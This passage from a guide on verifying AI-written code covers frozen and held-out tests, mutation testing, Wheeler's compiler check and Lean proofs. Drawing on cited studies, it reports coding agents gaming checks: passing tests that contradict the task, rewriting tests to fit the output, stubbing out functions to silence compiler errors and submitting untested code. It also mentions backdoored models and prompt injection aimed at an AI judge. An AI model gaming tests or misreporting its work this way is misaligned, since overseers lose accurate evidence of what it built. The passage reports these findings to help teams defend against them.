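2. Write tests from the specification. The checker receives the settled text and the interface, meaning the function's name, inputs and outputs. It doesn't receive the function's body or the builder's notes and tests. It writes an ordinary case for each requirement, cases on both sides of each limit, and cases that the program must refuse. If the order of events matters, it tests sequences, such as asking twice for the same refund.
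3. Freeze the tests. The team stores them where the builder can't edit them. Anyone who wants to change one has to point to the sentence in the specification that the test gets wrong.
4. Hold some back. The builder gets a few tests to work with and never sees the rest. When a held-out test fails, the builder learns the input, the program's output and the requirement it broke, but not the test's code.
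5. Open the code and add tests aimed at it. The checker can now look for branches that no test reaches and for limits that appear only in the code. It may add tests but not alter the frozen ones.

The checker reports faults and leaves the repairs to the builder. Sion and April insist on this because a checker that repairs the program has the same reasons as the builder to call the work finished.

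Each failure report also reveals a reserved test case to the builder, so fewer unseen cases remain. A team that expects many rounds should keep a separate set of tests and run it only once, just before release.

### What held-out tests reveal

Held-out tests are worth the trouble only if programs do worse on them than on the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked features one at a time, while the held-out tests combined them in ways the specification already required.

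Every leading agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests were often much lower. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between the two scores under each of three ways of organising the work. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Among the runs with the largest gaps, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though code size predicts the gap only loosely. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but no model eliminated them.

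Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the goal. That term is too broad, because the held-out tests are harder by design and the researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare in a sample of the programs. Most failures came from features that worked alone but not together. For a team deciding whether to release a product, the cause matters less than the size of the error in the visible score.

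Showing the builder more tests does not reliably close the gap. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on a compiler task, and hardly changed on several others.

A large visible test suite can still leave out a whole kind of input. Claude Opus 4.6 built a C compiler under human supervision, working against more than 900 test programs, all of them valid. On *SpecBench*, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. The checker should therefore include tests with inputs that the program must reject.

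In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often an agent passes a test by violating the specification. They altered tests to contradict the written task and told the agents to follow the task, so an agent that did as it was told would pass none of them. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks set in large existing codebases but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. With pairs of tests that contradicted each other, it passed 54% of the codebase tasks.

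Hiding the tests brought these rates close to zero but also lowered the agents' success on the original tasks, which is a good reason to leave the builder some visible tests. Letting the agent stop and report a faulty task cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and OpenAI o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's much less. These are all 2025 models, and current ones may behave differently. But giving a builder a way to dispute a test takes little effort, and disputes can also expose errors in the tests.

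### Mutation testing

The tests that Konstantinou and colleagues obtained from task descriptions executed more than 95% of the programs' lines on average but missed most of the faults. Coverage shows which lines ran, but not whether any test would have failed if those lines had been wrong. In mutation testing, a tool checks this directly by making one small change to the program, creating a mutant, and running the tests on it. A failing test kills the mutant, while a mutant that passes every test survives and may reveal a gap in the suite.

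Suppose the shop has corrected its function, which now ends

```python
    return (requested - delivered).days <= 30
```

and that its suite has two tests, a refund after 26 days and a refusal after 45. The tool changes `<=` to `<`. Both tests still pass, although a customer who asks on day 30 would now lose her refund. The checker consults the specification, finds that day 30 counts, and adds a test with delivery on 10 March and a request on 9 April. The correct function grants that refund and the mutant refuses it, so the new test kills the mutant.

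Some survivors are harmless. Changing `<= 30` to `< 31` makes no difference when the function counts whole days, and no test could ever detect it. Engineers exclude such equivalent mutants when they calculate the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants).

If the tool makes 50 mutants, 5 of them equivalent, and the tests kill 36, the score is 36 ÷ 45, or 80%.

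A high score shows that the tests detect small changes in the program, not that the program is right. If the shop ran the tool on the original, wrong function, which counts from the order date, a test suite based on the same misreading could still score 100%. Its tests for days 30 and 31 after the order would kill the mutant that replaces `<=` with `<`.

A checker can also reintroduce the builder's error at this stage. The quickest way to kill a mutant is to run the current program and save its output as the expected result, but then the program is again being tested against itself. The expected result has to come from the specification, even when the checker chose the input by looking at the code.

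### Property-based testing

An ordinary test checks one example. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Under the shop's policy, the time a parcel spends in transit shouldn't affect the customer's right to a refund. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, the checker can write that rule as follows:

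```python
from datetime import date, timedelta
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(
    delivered=st.dates(date(2026, 1, 1), date(2026, 12, 31)),
    wait=st.integers(0, 60),
    transit_a=st.integers(0, 30),
    transit_b=st.integers(0, 30),
)
def test_transit_time_is_irrelevant(delivered, wait, transit_a, transit_b):
    requested = delivered + timedelta(days=wait)
    a = can_refund(delivered - timedelta(days=transit_a), delivered, requested)
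    b = can_refund(delivered - timedelta(days=transit_b), delivered, requested)
    assert a == b
```

Each trial generates a delivery date, a waiting time and two possible transit times, then checks that the decision is the same for both transit times. The wrong function fails because, when a customer asks the day after delivery, it grants the refund if the parcel took no time to arrive and refuses it if the parcel took 30 days. The checker could write this test without thinking of that case or working out the right decision for it, because it only had to specify that the two decisions should match.

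A rule only helps if the likely errors would break it. "A customer who asks later is never treated better than one who asks earlier" holds for both the policy and the wrong function, so it wouldn't catch the error. The transit rule would miss a function that allowed 20 days after delivery instead of 30. Properties therefore work best alongside a few examples whose answers the policy's owner has confirmed.

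### Does a fresh checker write better tests?

Sion and April tested their procedure in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis they registered in advance. They used three small Python services, each with a specification of ten requirements. They wrote one themselves, a service that stores documents and takes payments. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service. Each service came with a correct reference program, a few visible tests, a larger suite of hidden tests and several seeded faults. The 46 faults across the three services were each a single local edit to the reference program that the visible tests missed and the hidden tests caught.

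Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, received the specification and the visible tests, wrote the program and its own tests, and revised both for up to five rounds. A checker in a fresh session then wrote more tests. The checker was also Sonnet 5.5 in some conditions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one. The researchers ran the whole process five times for each service, which gave 15 units.

The table shows the percentage of seeded faults that each set of tests detected. The last column is the average over the three services.

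| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Documents | Booking | Loans | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder, with its own code in view | 77.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 85.1 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification only | 84.3 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification and code together | 91.4 | 96.5 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification first, then code | 92.9 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 95.4 |
| Fresh GPT-5.5, specification first, then code | 72.9 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 85.1 |

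The full procedure raised detection from 85% to 95%. The fresh checker detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder did, the builder detected one more often, and they tied on the other 34. A split that uneven would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses).

The builder had handled the difficult interactions correctly but hadn't tested them all. In the documents service, for example, it tied a payment's retry key, which prevents a double charge, to the user and not to the login session, but none of its tests checked this. A later change that tied the key to the session would have passed them all. Across this fault and a similar one, the builder's tests detected none of ten cases, while the fresh checker's tests detected six.

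GPT-5.5 did no better than the builder's own tests and worse than the fresh copy of the builder's model. A different vendor might still help, because with only one pair of models we can't separate the effect of changing vendor from a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 also used just over half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Sonnet for the same task.

Extra effort may also account for some of the gain from a fresh session. The full procedure used about 126,000 additional tokens per unit and gave the checker surviving mutants to work on. No condition gave the builder the same budget to extend its own tests. The experiment therefore supports adding a second round of testing, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the fresh start.

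#### Why seeing the code did no harm here

The checker that saw the code from the start detected 93.7% of faults, compared with 90.6% for the one that had only the specification. This seems to contradict what Konstantinou and colleagues found, but the code in their experiment was always wrong. Here, the builder's final programs passed every visible and hidden test in all 15 units, so the checker was reading correct code and had no error to copy. The researchers measured detection by running the checker's tests on faults planted elsewhere.

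A team doesn't know in advance whether its code is right. Writing the first tests from the specification protects the team if the code is wrong, and the team can still get the benefit of seeing correct code by reading it afterwards.

The absence of faulty programs is also the experiment's main limitation. It measured how well tests catch planted errors rather than the errors a coding agent makes, and it couldn't measure whether the procedure would have stopped a bad release. The services were also small and precisely specified. On the loan service, there was no difference between the builder and the fresh checkers that used the same model.

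#### Correct programs that failed the gate

The researchers also simulated a release gate that blocked any program that failed a test. The gate blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 units with the full procedure, and in none with only the builder's tests.

A defect in the test runner caused many of these blocks. The checkers had written some tests in a common style that runs one test on a list of inputs. The runner called those tests without inputs, so they crashed on every program, including the reference. The defect accounted for 282 of the 323 tests the researchers had counted as invalid. A builder pointed out the problem when it disputed the failures, and it did not change its correct code.

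When Sion and April rescored the same tests with the repaired runner, the gate still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. The remaining cause was tests that required a wrong answer, or required a specific answer where the specification left it open. These made up only 0.7% of the tests in the full procedure, but one such test is enough to block a release when every test must pass. If a suite had 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong test would be 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%.

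Someone therefore has to check each disputed test against the specification before relying on the gate's verdict. The runner should also report a test it can't run as an error in the evidence, not as a failure of the program.

### Separate agents for coding and testing

Scientific code is a harder case, because a program can produce plausible numbers and still be wrong. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied finite element analysis, in which engineers predict how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. They gave six models 17 programming tasks, five times each, in two agent systems that let the models run and revise their code.

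In 249 of these runs, the agent checked and submitted a program that then failed the independent evaluation. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent's tests rested on the same error or unproven assumption as the code. In one run, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used that misinterpretation to calculate both the program's results and the results its tests expected. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of the five independent checks.

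Incomplete testing was more common than shared error. The agents left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs in 73.1% of the failed runs, and in 70.3% they relied on general consistency checks that a wrong program could also pass. In 12.0% they changed a test, or their reading of its result, to fit the program's output. In 6.0% they changed the code after the last test and submitted it without retesting. Freezing the tests prevents the agent from rewriting them to fit the output, and running the whole suite on the exact version to be released ensures that late changes are tested.

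These percentages are less precise than they look. AI judges assigned the categories, and a run could fall into several. The three judges gave identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest. The percentages also cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often an agent's tests share an error with its code in general.

The failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try separate agents for coding and testing. The tester received the specification and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent the coder written feedback with the names of the failing tests. Only the tester could approve the final submission.

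The highest-scoring pair, with GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, produced a correct program in 79 of 85 runs. The estimated chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed was 88.8%. With the roles reversed, the pair succeeded in 75 of 85 runs, and the estimated chance of three successes was 84.7%. Among models working alone with tools, Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated chance of three successes, at 78.8%.

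In the winning assignment, Astra wrote the code and Fable wrote the tests, the reverse of what the models' separate results would suggest. When each of 15 models had to answer in one attempt without running anything, Fable was the best coder, with 87.1% of its programs correct, and Astra was the best tester. Astra's tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones 82.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for Fable's. The two assignments differed by only four runs, which could easily be chance, so the result is no reason to prefer either one, but it suggests that a team should try both.

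It is unclear how much the separation itself contributed. The researchers didn't run Astra or Fable alone with tools, and tools by themselves raised Opus 5's chance of three successes from 65.9% to as much as 78.8%. The pair also combined two vendors' models, so the benefit could come from the tools, the second model, the separate roles or a combination.

One run shows more clearly what a separate tester can add. Fable had written a program to calculate how a stretchy material deforms, and its result matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. A correction reduced the failures to 4. Astra then tested whether moving the whole boundary by the same amount moved every interior point by that amount too, as it must in any correct program. One interior point moved wrongly, and Fable traced the fault to an incorrect derivative. The third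 version passed all 27 tests Astra had built up, and then passed the independent evaluation.

### A wrong specification

These methods are all forms of verification, so none of them can show whether the specification is right. Suppose the head of customer service wanted to give customers 60 days over the Christmas period but forgot to write it down. A checker working only from the policy would write tests that expect the program to refuse a December customer on day 31. The program would pass those tests and the held-out tests, and the tests would catch the mutants.

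Writing tests first does help with unclear specifications. To write an expected result, the checker has to decide what a sentence in the specification means, and it may notice that the meaning is unclear. In Sion and April's experiment, checkers that worked from the specification first reported at least one open question in 91.1% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. The Sonnet checkers that started from the specification raised two of these in most runs, but the builder, the checker that saw the code from the start and GPT-5.5 never did.

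No checker in any condition asked whether an administrator should be able to read every document. The rule that users can read only their own documents is clear, so nothing in the text raises the question. Someone who has run such a service would think to ask, because they know that staff sometimes need to open a customer's file.

A vague specification is still a better basis for tests than the code. Konstantinou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with task descriptions that Akli and colleagues had deliberately weakened for an earlier study. Tests written from these descriptions detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written with the code in view. However, weakening the descriptions hadn't changed the right answers, which the researchers knew. When a specification is wrong, tests that follow it faithfully will reject a correct program.

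The shop can best protect itself by showing the policy's owner a few sample decisions before anyone freezes the tests. A manager may readily approve "30 calendar days after delivery", but hesitate to refuse a refund to a customer who received a present on 10 December, opened it on the 25th and asked for the refund on 10 January.

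## Using checks that do not rely on a language model

A type checker or proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and it gives the same result each time it examines the same code. Language models are less consistent. Ghanem cites a study by Ullah and colleagues in which trivial renaming changed, in about one case in six, GPT-4's verdict on whether a program was vulnerable. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent, but a team can rely on a mechanical check's consistency without measuring it. However, each mechanical check covers only certain faults.

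### What each check covers

A type checker confirms that each part of a program receives the kind of data it expects. It would reject a call that passes the text "10 March" to a function that needs a date. In the shop's refund function, the order date and the delivery date are both dates, so a type checker accepts the version that counts from the wrong one. The shop could define the two as separate types and write a refund rule that accepts only a delivery date. Someone who understands the policy has to choose which date the rule accepts, because an agent that misreads "receipt" would probably choose the order date.

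A static analyser searches a program's text, without running it, for known kinds of fault, such as putting a customer's message straight into a database command. The wrong refund function takes the delivery date as an input but never uses it, and many analysers would report that. The warning contains nothing about the policy, though, and an agent could clear it by deleting the input. An analyser finds only the faults that somebody wrote a rule for, and it also flags some harmless code.

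A memory sanitiser adds checks to a program and stops it when it misuses memory, such as by reading memory it has already released. It checks only the code that runs, so a fuzzer helps by generating huge numbers of inputs, many of them malformed, and watching for crashes. Neither tool can detect a wrong answer that looks normal unless the team also specifies a property that answers must satisfy.

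Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and reports where their outputs differ. If one is an established program that people trust, its outputs serve as the expected answers, so the comparison can reveal wrong answers as well as crashes. It can't reveal an error when both programs make the same mistake.

All of these checks except the type checker and the static analyser depend on which inputs somebody tries. A machine-checked proof covers every input. Its author writes a precise statement about the program and a proof that the statement is true, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones.

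| Fault | Type checker | Static analyser | Memory sanitiser | Fuzzer | Trusted program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passed where the code needs a date | Yes | Often | No | If it causes a crash | If the outputs differ | If the statement covers it |
| Memory read after release | In some languages | Some cases | Yes, in code that runs | Yes, with a sanitiser | If the outputs differ | If the statement covers it |
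| Crash on malformed input | Rarely | Some cases | Only for memory errors | Yes, if it generates the input | Yes, if somebody tries the input | If the statement covers it |
| Behaviour changed by a rewrite | No | No | No | Only alongside the old program | Yes, on the inputs tried | If the statement requires the old behaviour |
| Refund refused on day 30 | No | No | No | No | If the trusted program is right | If the statement sets the limit correctly |
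| "Receipt" misread in the specification too | No | Only by luck, as with the unused date | No | No | If the trusted program is right | No |
| Accurate but rude reply | No | No | No | No | No | No |

The bottom rows matter most for the refund assistant, and their checks mostly fail or require someone to already have the right answer.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler at Anthropic. They produced about 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

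For most of the project, each agent picked a different failing test from existing test suites. That stopped working when the agents began to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because it is one enormous task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini therefore brought in GCC, an established compiler, as a reference:

1. The test harness compiled a random selection of files, most of the kernel, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
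2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search.

If one file out of 1,000 is causing the failure, repeatedly halving the set of possible files finds it in about ten rounds. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Some files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to search for faulty pairs.

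GCC gave the agents a check they couldn't influence. The agents' compiler eventually built a version of Linux that starts on three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But the harness only checked whether the kernel worked, so an error with no visible effect could have gone undetected.

The kernel is also valid C throughout, so building it cannot show whether a compiler rejects invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues found that a C compiler built by Opus 4.6 accepted invalid programs. A team could look for such errors by giving invalid programs to both compilers and checking that both reject them.

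Claude's compiler still depended on GCC, the reference compiler, for one step. Starting Linux on x86 processors requires a small piece of 16-bit code that must fit in 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step, and comparing the result with GCC's can't test Claude's compiler there.

Agreement with GCC also does not show whether people can maintain the code. Carlini judged the code reasonable but nowhere near expert work. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, an experienced compiler engineer, reviewed it and was generally impressed.

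### Porting Bun to another language

In a port, programmers rewrite an existing program in another language while trying to keep its behavior the same, so they can check the new program's output against the old one's. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from Zig to Rust. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. With about 64 instances running at a time, the model translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days.

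Bun's tests were already in a third language, TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions, and the agents that wrote the Rust code didn't choose the results it had to match. But people may not have written every test. Sumner doesn't say who wrote them, and Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project, mentions in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that an account called RoboBun became Bun's most active contributor.

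The Rust compiler was the first check, and at one point it reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents cleared their errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner stopped this by changing the instructions to the AI reviewers. He merged the port after every test had passed on Linux, macOS and Windows and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million comparisons, and the team skipped or deleted no tests.

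The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, an expression inside a Zig assertion always runs, but the Rust assertion that the agents used drops the expression from the version that users receive. One such expression registered a file for live reloading, so live reloading broke in some projects, although it worked in the developers' debugging version.

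In another regression, an agent wrote a placeholder value of 64 where the old code had used a block size of up to 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached. Two Claude reviewers had compared every translated file with its original, but some of these errors may have been harder to notice because the translation closely resembled the Zig code.

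The placeholder also exposed an older mistake. The Zig code could write just past the end of a list, and the agents had copied this error into the Rust version. Comparing the two programs couldn't reveal an error they shared. Rust checks such writes as the program runs, so the mistake caused a crash that somebody could investigate.

A difference from the old program isn't always a fault, either. One test gave Bun data nested 25,000 levels deep and expected an error. The new version used less memory for each level, so it read the data successfully and failed the test.

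#### Can a test suite that missed the old bugs check the new code?

Kelley asks why anyone should trust the tests to check a million new lines of code when they hadn't caught the bugs that prompted the rewrite. He has a point about the tests. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes, and the tests had missed them. Passing the tests shows only that the port preserves the behaviour somebody thought to test.

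The objection is weaker for memory errors, because Rust's compiler rejects many of them whether or not a test exists. That protection is only partial in code marked `unsafe`, which makes up about 4% of the new codebase. Fuzzing adds some evidence about other faults. A new fuzzer has run Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and other structured text, 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Sumner says the team fuzzed the old version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told Zig's developers that it wasn't fuzzing anything.

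Neither Sumner nor Kelley is neutral, since Sumner works for the company that sells the model and Kelley leads the project that Bun left. Use by other people will be better evidence than either account. Willison confirmed that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code on users' machines by 19 July, but Bun had not yet put it in an ordinary release. Claude Code is a demanding test, but it is one program that uses only part of Bun, so the count of 19 is a minimum.

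### A compiler that corrupts what it builds

Both projects relied on a compiler to translate their source code faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how this trust could fail in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, then use the old version to build the new one. Thompson described a corrupted compiler that recognises two programs. When it compiles the program that handles logins, it adds a secret password. When it compiles its own source code, it adds both tricks to the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source, so anyone who reads it finds nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupted version still produces another corrupted compiler.

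David A. Wheeler's remedy, which he published in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation, brings in a second compiler. Suppose a team has the source code of a compiler, S, and a working copy, A, that somebody claims to have built from it. The team also has an unrelated compiler, T. In the simplest case, where A can compile its own source, the method has four steps:

1. Compile S with A. The result should match A byte for byte. If it doesn't, the build may include something that varies, such as the time of day, and the team has to remove that first.
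2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from A's because T translates code in its own way. But B comes from the same source as A, so it should behave as A is supposed to behave.
3. Compile S with B to get another compiler, C.
4. Compare C with A, byte for byte.

If A has not been tampered with, A and B do the same job and must produce identical output from the same source. Those outputs are A and C, so A and C match. If A contains Thompson's tricks, it has instructions that C lacks, and comparing the two reveals them.

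T can have faults or even be malicious, as long as it contains no trick aimed at this compiler. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways to defeat the method. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, so somebody must investigate it. A match shows that A corresponds to S, but somebody still has to read S to check whether it is harmless. Wheeler applied the method to several compilers, including GCC, and it detected a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

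Coding agents raise a similar concern. Ghanem cites a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model trained to insert exploitable bugs under a certain condition kept doing so after safety training. An agent's bugs are at least in the source code, where people and analysers can look for them. But Wheeler's method can't rule out this behaviour in the agent itself. The method needs two tools that must produce identical output from the same input, and two models will write different programs for the same request even if neither was trained to insert bugs. A team can use the method on compilers that agents write or modify, if the compilers can compile themselves and the builds are repeatable.

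### Mathematics with and without machine-checked proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker confirms every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

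A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, correcting proofs, statements and hypotheses. Lean is good at catching a wrong sign in a proof. But without knowing how many of the faulty manuscripts had Lean proofs, we can't tell from the withdrawals how much more reliable the Lean-checked results are.

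Human review of the rest will be slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean had verified only one of the seven. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

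#### When the proof and the paper differ

A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they didn't correspond. One lemma in the paper claims that controlling *m* derivatives of a solution takes *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in Lean is weaker, because it requires *m* + 5, and its proof uses a different calculation.

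For example, x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues wrote a false proof of this that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked GPT-6 Astra to put that argument into Lean. The model instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted a proof might have concluded that the original was sound.

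The researchers don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean code proves the theorem, but the paper's argument still needs human review. A software team has the same problem when an agent supplies a verified function with a written explanation, because the proof covers only the function and the explanation may describe something else.

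Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

#### A valid proof of the wrong rule

In software, the more serious danger is that the statement itself is wrong. Suppose the shop's agent writes the refund function in Lean, with dates as day numbers, and proves a theorem about it:

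```lean
def canRefund (ordered delivered requested : Int) : Bool :=
  decide (requested - ordered ≤ 30)

theorem refund_rule (o d r : Int) :
    canRefund o d r = true ↔ r - o ≤ 30 := by
  simp [canRefund]
```

The theorem states that the function grants a refund exactly when the request comes no more than 30 days after the order. Lean accepts the proof, so the theorem holds for every possible date. But the function implements the wrong policy, because the agent misread "receipt" as the order date. The agent put the same mistake into both the function and the theorem, so the proof can't expose it.

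The head of customer service can discover this without reading Lean if an engineer applies the statement to cases she has already decided. The statement rules out a refund for a customer who asked for one 35 days after ordering but 26 days after delivery, whereas she would grant it.

Bastounis and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate mismatches, so they don't report how often an AI-written statement is valid but means the wrong thing. A team can estimate this rate for its own work by having a model write formal statements for many requirements, keeping 50 that the proof checker accepts, and comparing each with cases that the requirement's owner has decided. If 5 of the 50 were wrong, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. The cases may miss some errors, so the true rate could be higher.

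### Checks that accept anything

Simpler mechanical checks can be wrong in the same way. In their work on seeded faults, Bhardwaj and colleagues examined their own catalogue of 69 automated agent workflows, each with a fixed check that decides when the work is done. They found 47 checks that could pass almost anything, all in code that had already passed review and shipped. The catalogue isn't a sample of the industry, but the result shows how easily a reviewer can overlook a useless check.

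Some of these checks pass when the material they should examine is missing. An empty report passes a check for broken links, so an agent could satisfy the check by deleting the text. One real check for invented legal citations built its search from a list of genuine sources, so it never examined fictitious cases attributed to sources that weren't on the list. The usual fix is to require that the material exists before judging it.

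Other checks take the answer from the component they are judging. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three of these in a later audit, including a test of a platform's installation rules that queried a stand-in instead of the platform. Such checks have to get the value from a source the component can't control, and requiring the material to exist doesn't ensure that. For the shop, a check on the refund total should read the payment records, because the assistant's log would contain any mistake the assistant made.

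A check may also fail to run because a file is unreadable. Bhardwaj and colleagues then treat the work as failed if the builder was responsible for the file, and the check as needing repair if the file belongs to the checker.

### Behaviour with no mechanical oracle

A program that follows fixed rules can confirm that an order exists, that the refund matches the price paid and that the reply gives the right deadline. It can't determine whether a refusal is tactful, or whether the assistant should have passed a bereaved customer to a member of staff. The shop could easily check that every refusal contains the word "sorry", but it would learn very little about tone.

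Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that requirements which seem to need judgement can usually be reduced to fixed rules. That may be true of their workflows, which produce documents and code with definite requirements. It is less plausible for open conversation, where the team needs people or an AI judge.

If the team uses both kinds of check, it should require every reply to pass both. Suppose a mechanical check wrongly accepts 5 of 100 bad replies. Adding even a poor AI judge can't raise that number, because the judge can't reverse a rejection by the mechanical check. It can only catch some of the 5 or wrongly reject good replies. A customer who hides instructions to the judge in a message therefore can't use them to get a refund above the limit, because the mechanical check enforces it. The customer might still get a rude reply approved, because only the judge assesses tone.

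## Choosing a reviewer: the same model, another model or a person

A mechanical check can confirm that a refund matches the price paid, but a reviewer still has to read a change for faults that no rule covers. The reviewer may be the model that made the change, another model or a person. The table lists these options from cheapest to most expensive.

| Reviewer | What it no longer shares with the builder | What it may still share |
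|---|---|---|
| The same session | Nothing | Everything |
| The same model in a fresh session | The conversation, including the builder's notes and reasons | The weights and the training |
| Another model | The conversation and the weights | Much of the training data, and training of the same kind |
| Several models | The same, and one model may cover another's gaps | Gaps that all the models have |
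| A person | The conversation, the weights and the kind of training | A misreading of an ambiguous sentence, or the AI's verdict if they read it first |

A fresh session costs little more than the original one and keeps out the builder's notes. It can also hide who wrote the code, which should remove a cue that can bias the review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rating code patches for correctness from 0 to 10 gave their own patches higher marks than identical patches attributed to other models.

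### One review by each of two models

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared most of these options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean, ten each of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. It then planted 150 errors, five in each artefact, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function.

The experiment had ten review conditions. In four, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own artefacts in the session where it wrote them, a second time in that session, as a sub-agent also given the original request, or in a fresh session given only the artefact. In the other six, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the artefacts with or without the original request. Each condition covered every artefact three times, for 900 sessions in total. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

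Song scored each condition by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that matched a planted error. GPT-5.4 with the original request scored highest at 32.3%, followed among the main options by Claude in a fresh session at 28.6% and Claude in the original session at 27.1%, but these differences could be due to chance. Only the second look in the same session, at 21.7%, was significantly worse than a fresh session, so asking the builder to check again is a poor use of a review.

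Pairs of reviews differed more. One fresh-session review by Claude found 56 of the 150 errors. Adding a second one raised the total to 64 (42.7%), while adding a GPT-5.4 review instead raised it to 85 (56.7%). The 95% interval for the 14-point difference runs from 6.7 to 22.0 points. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 58.0%.

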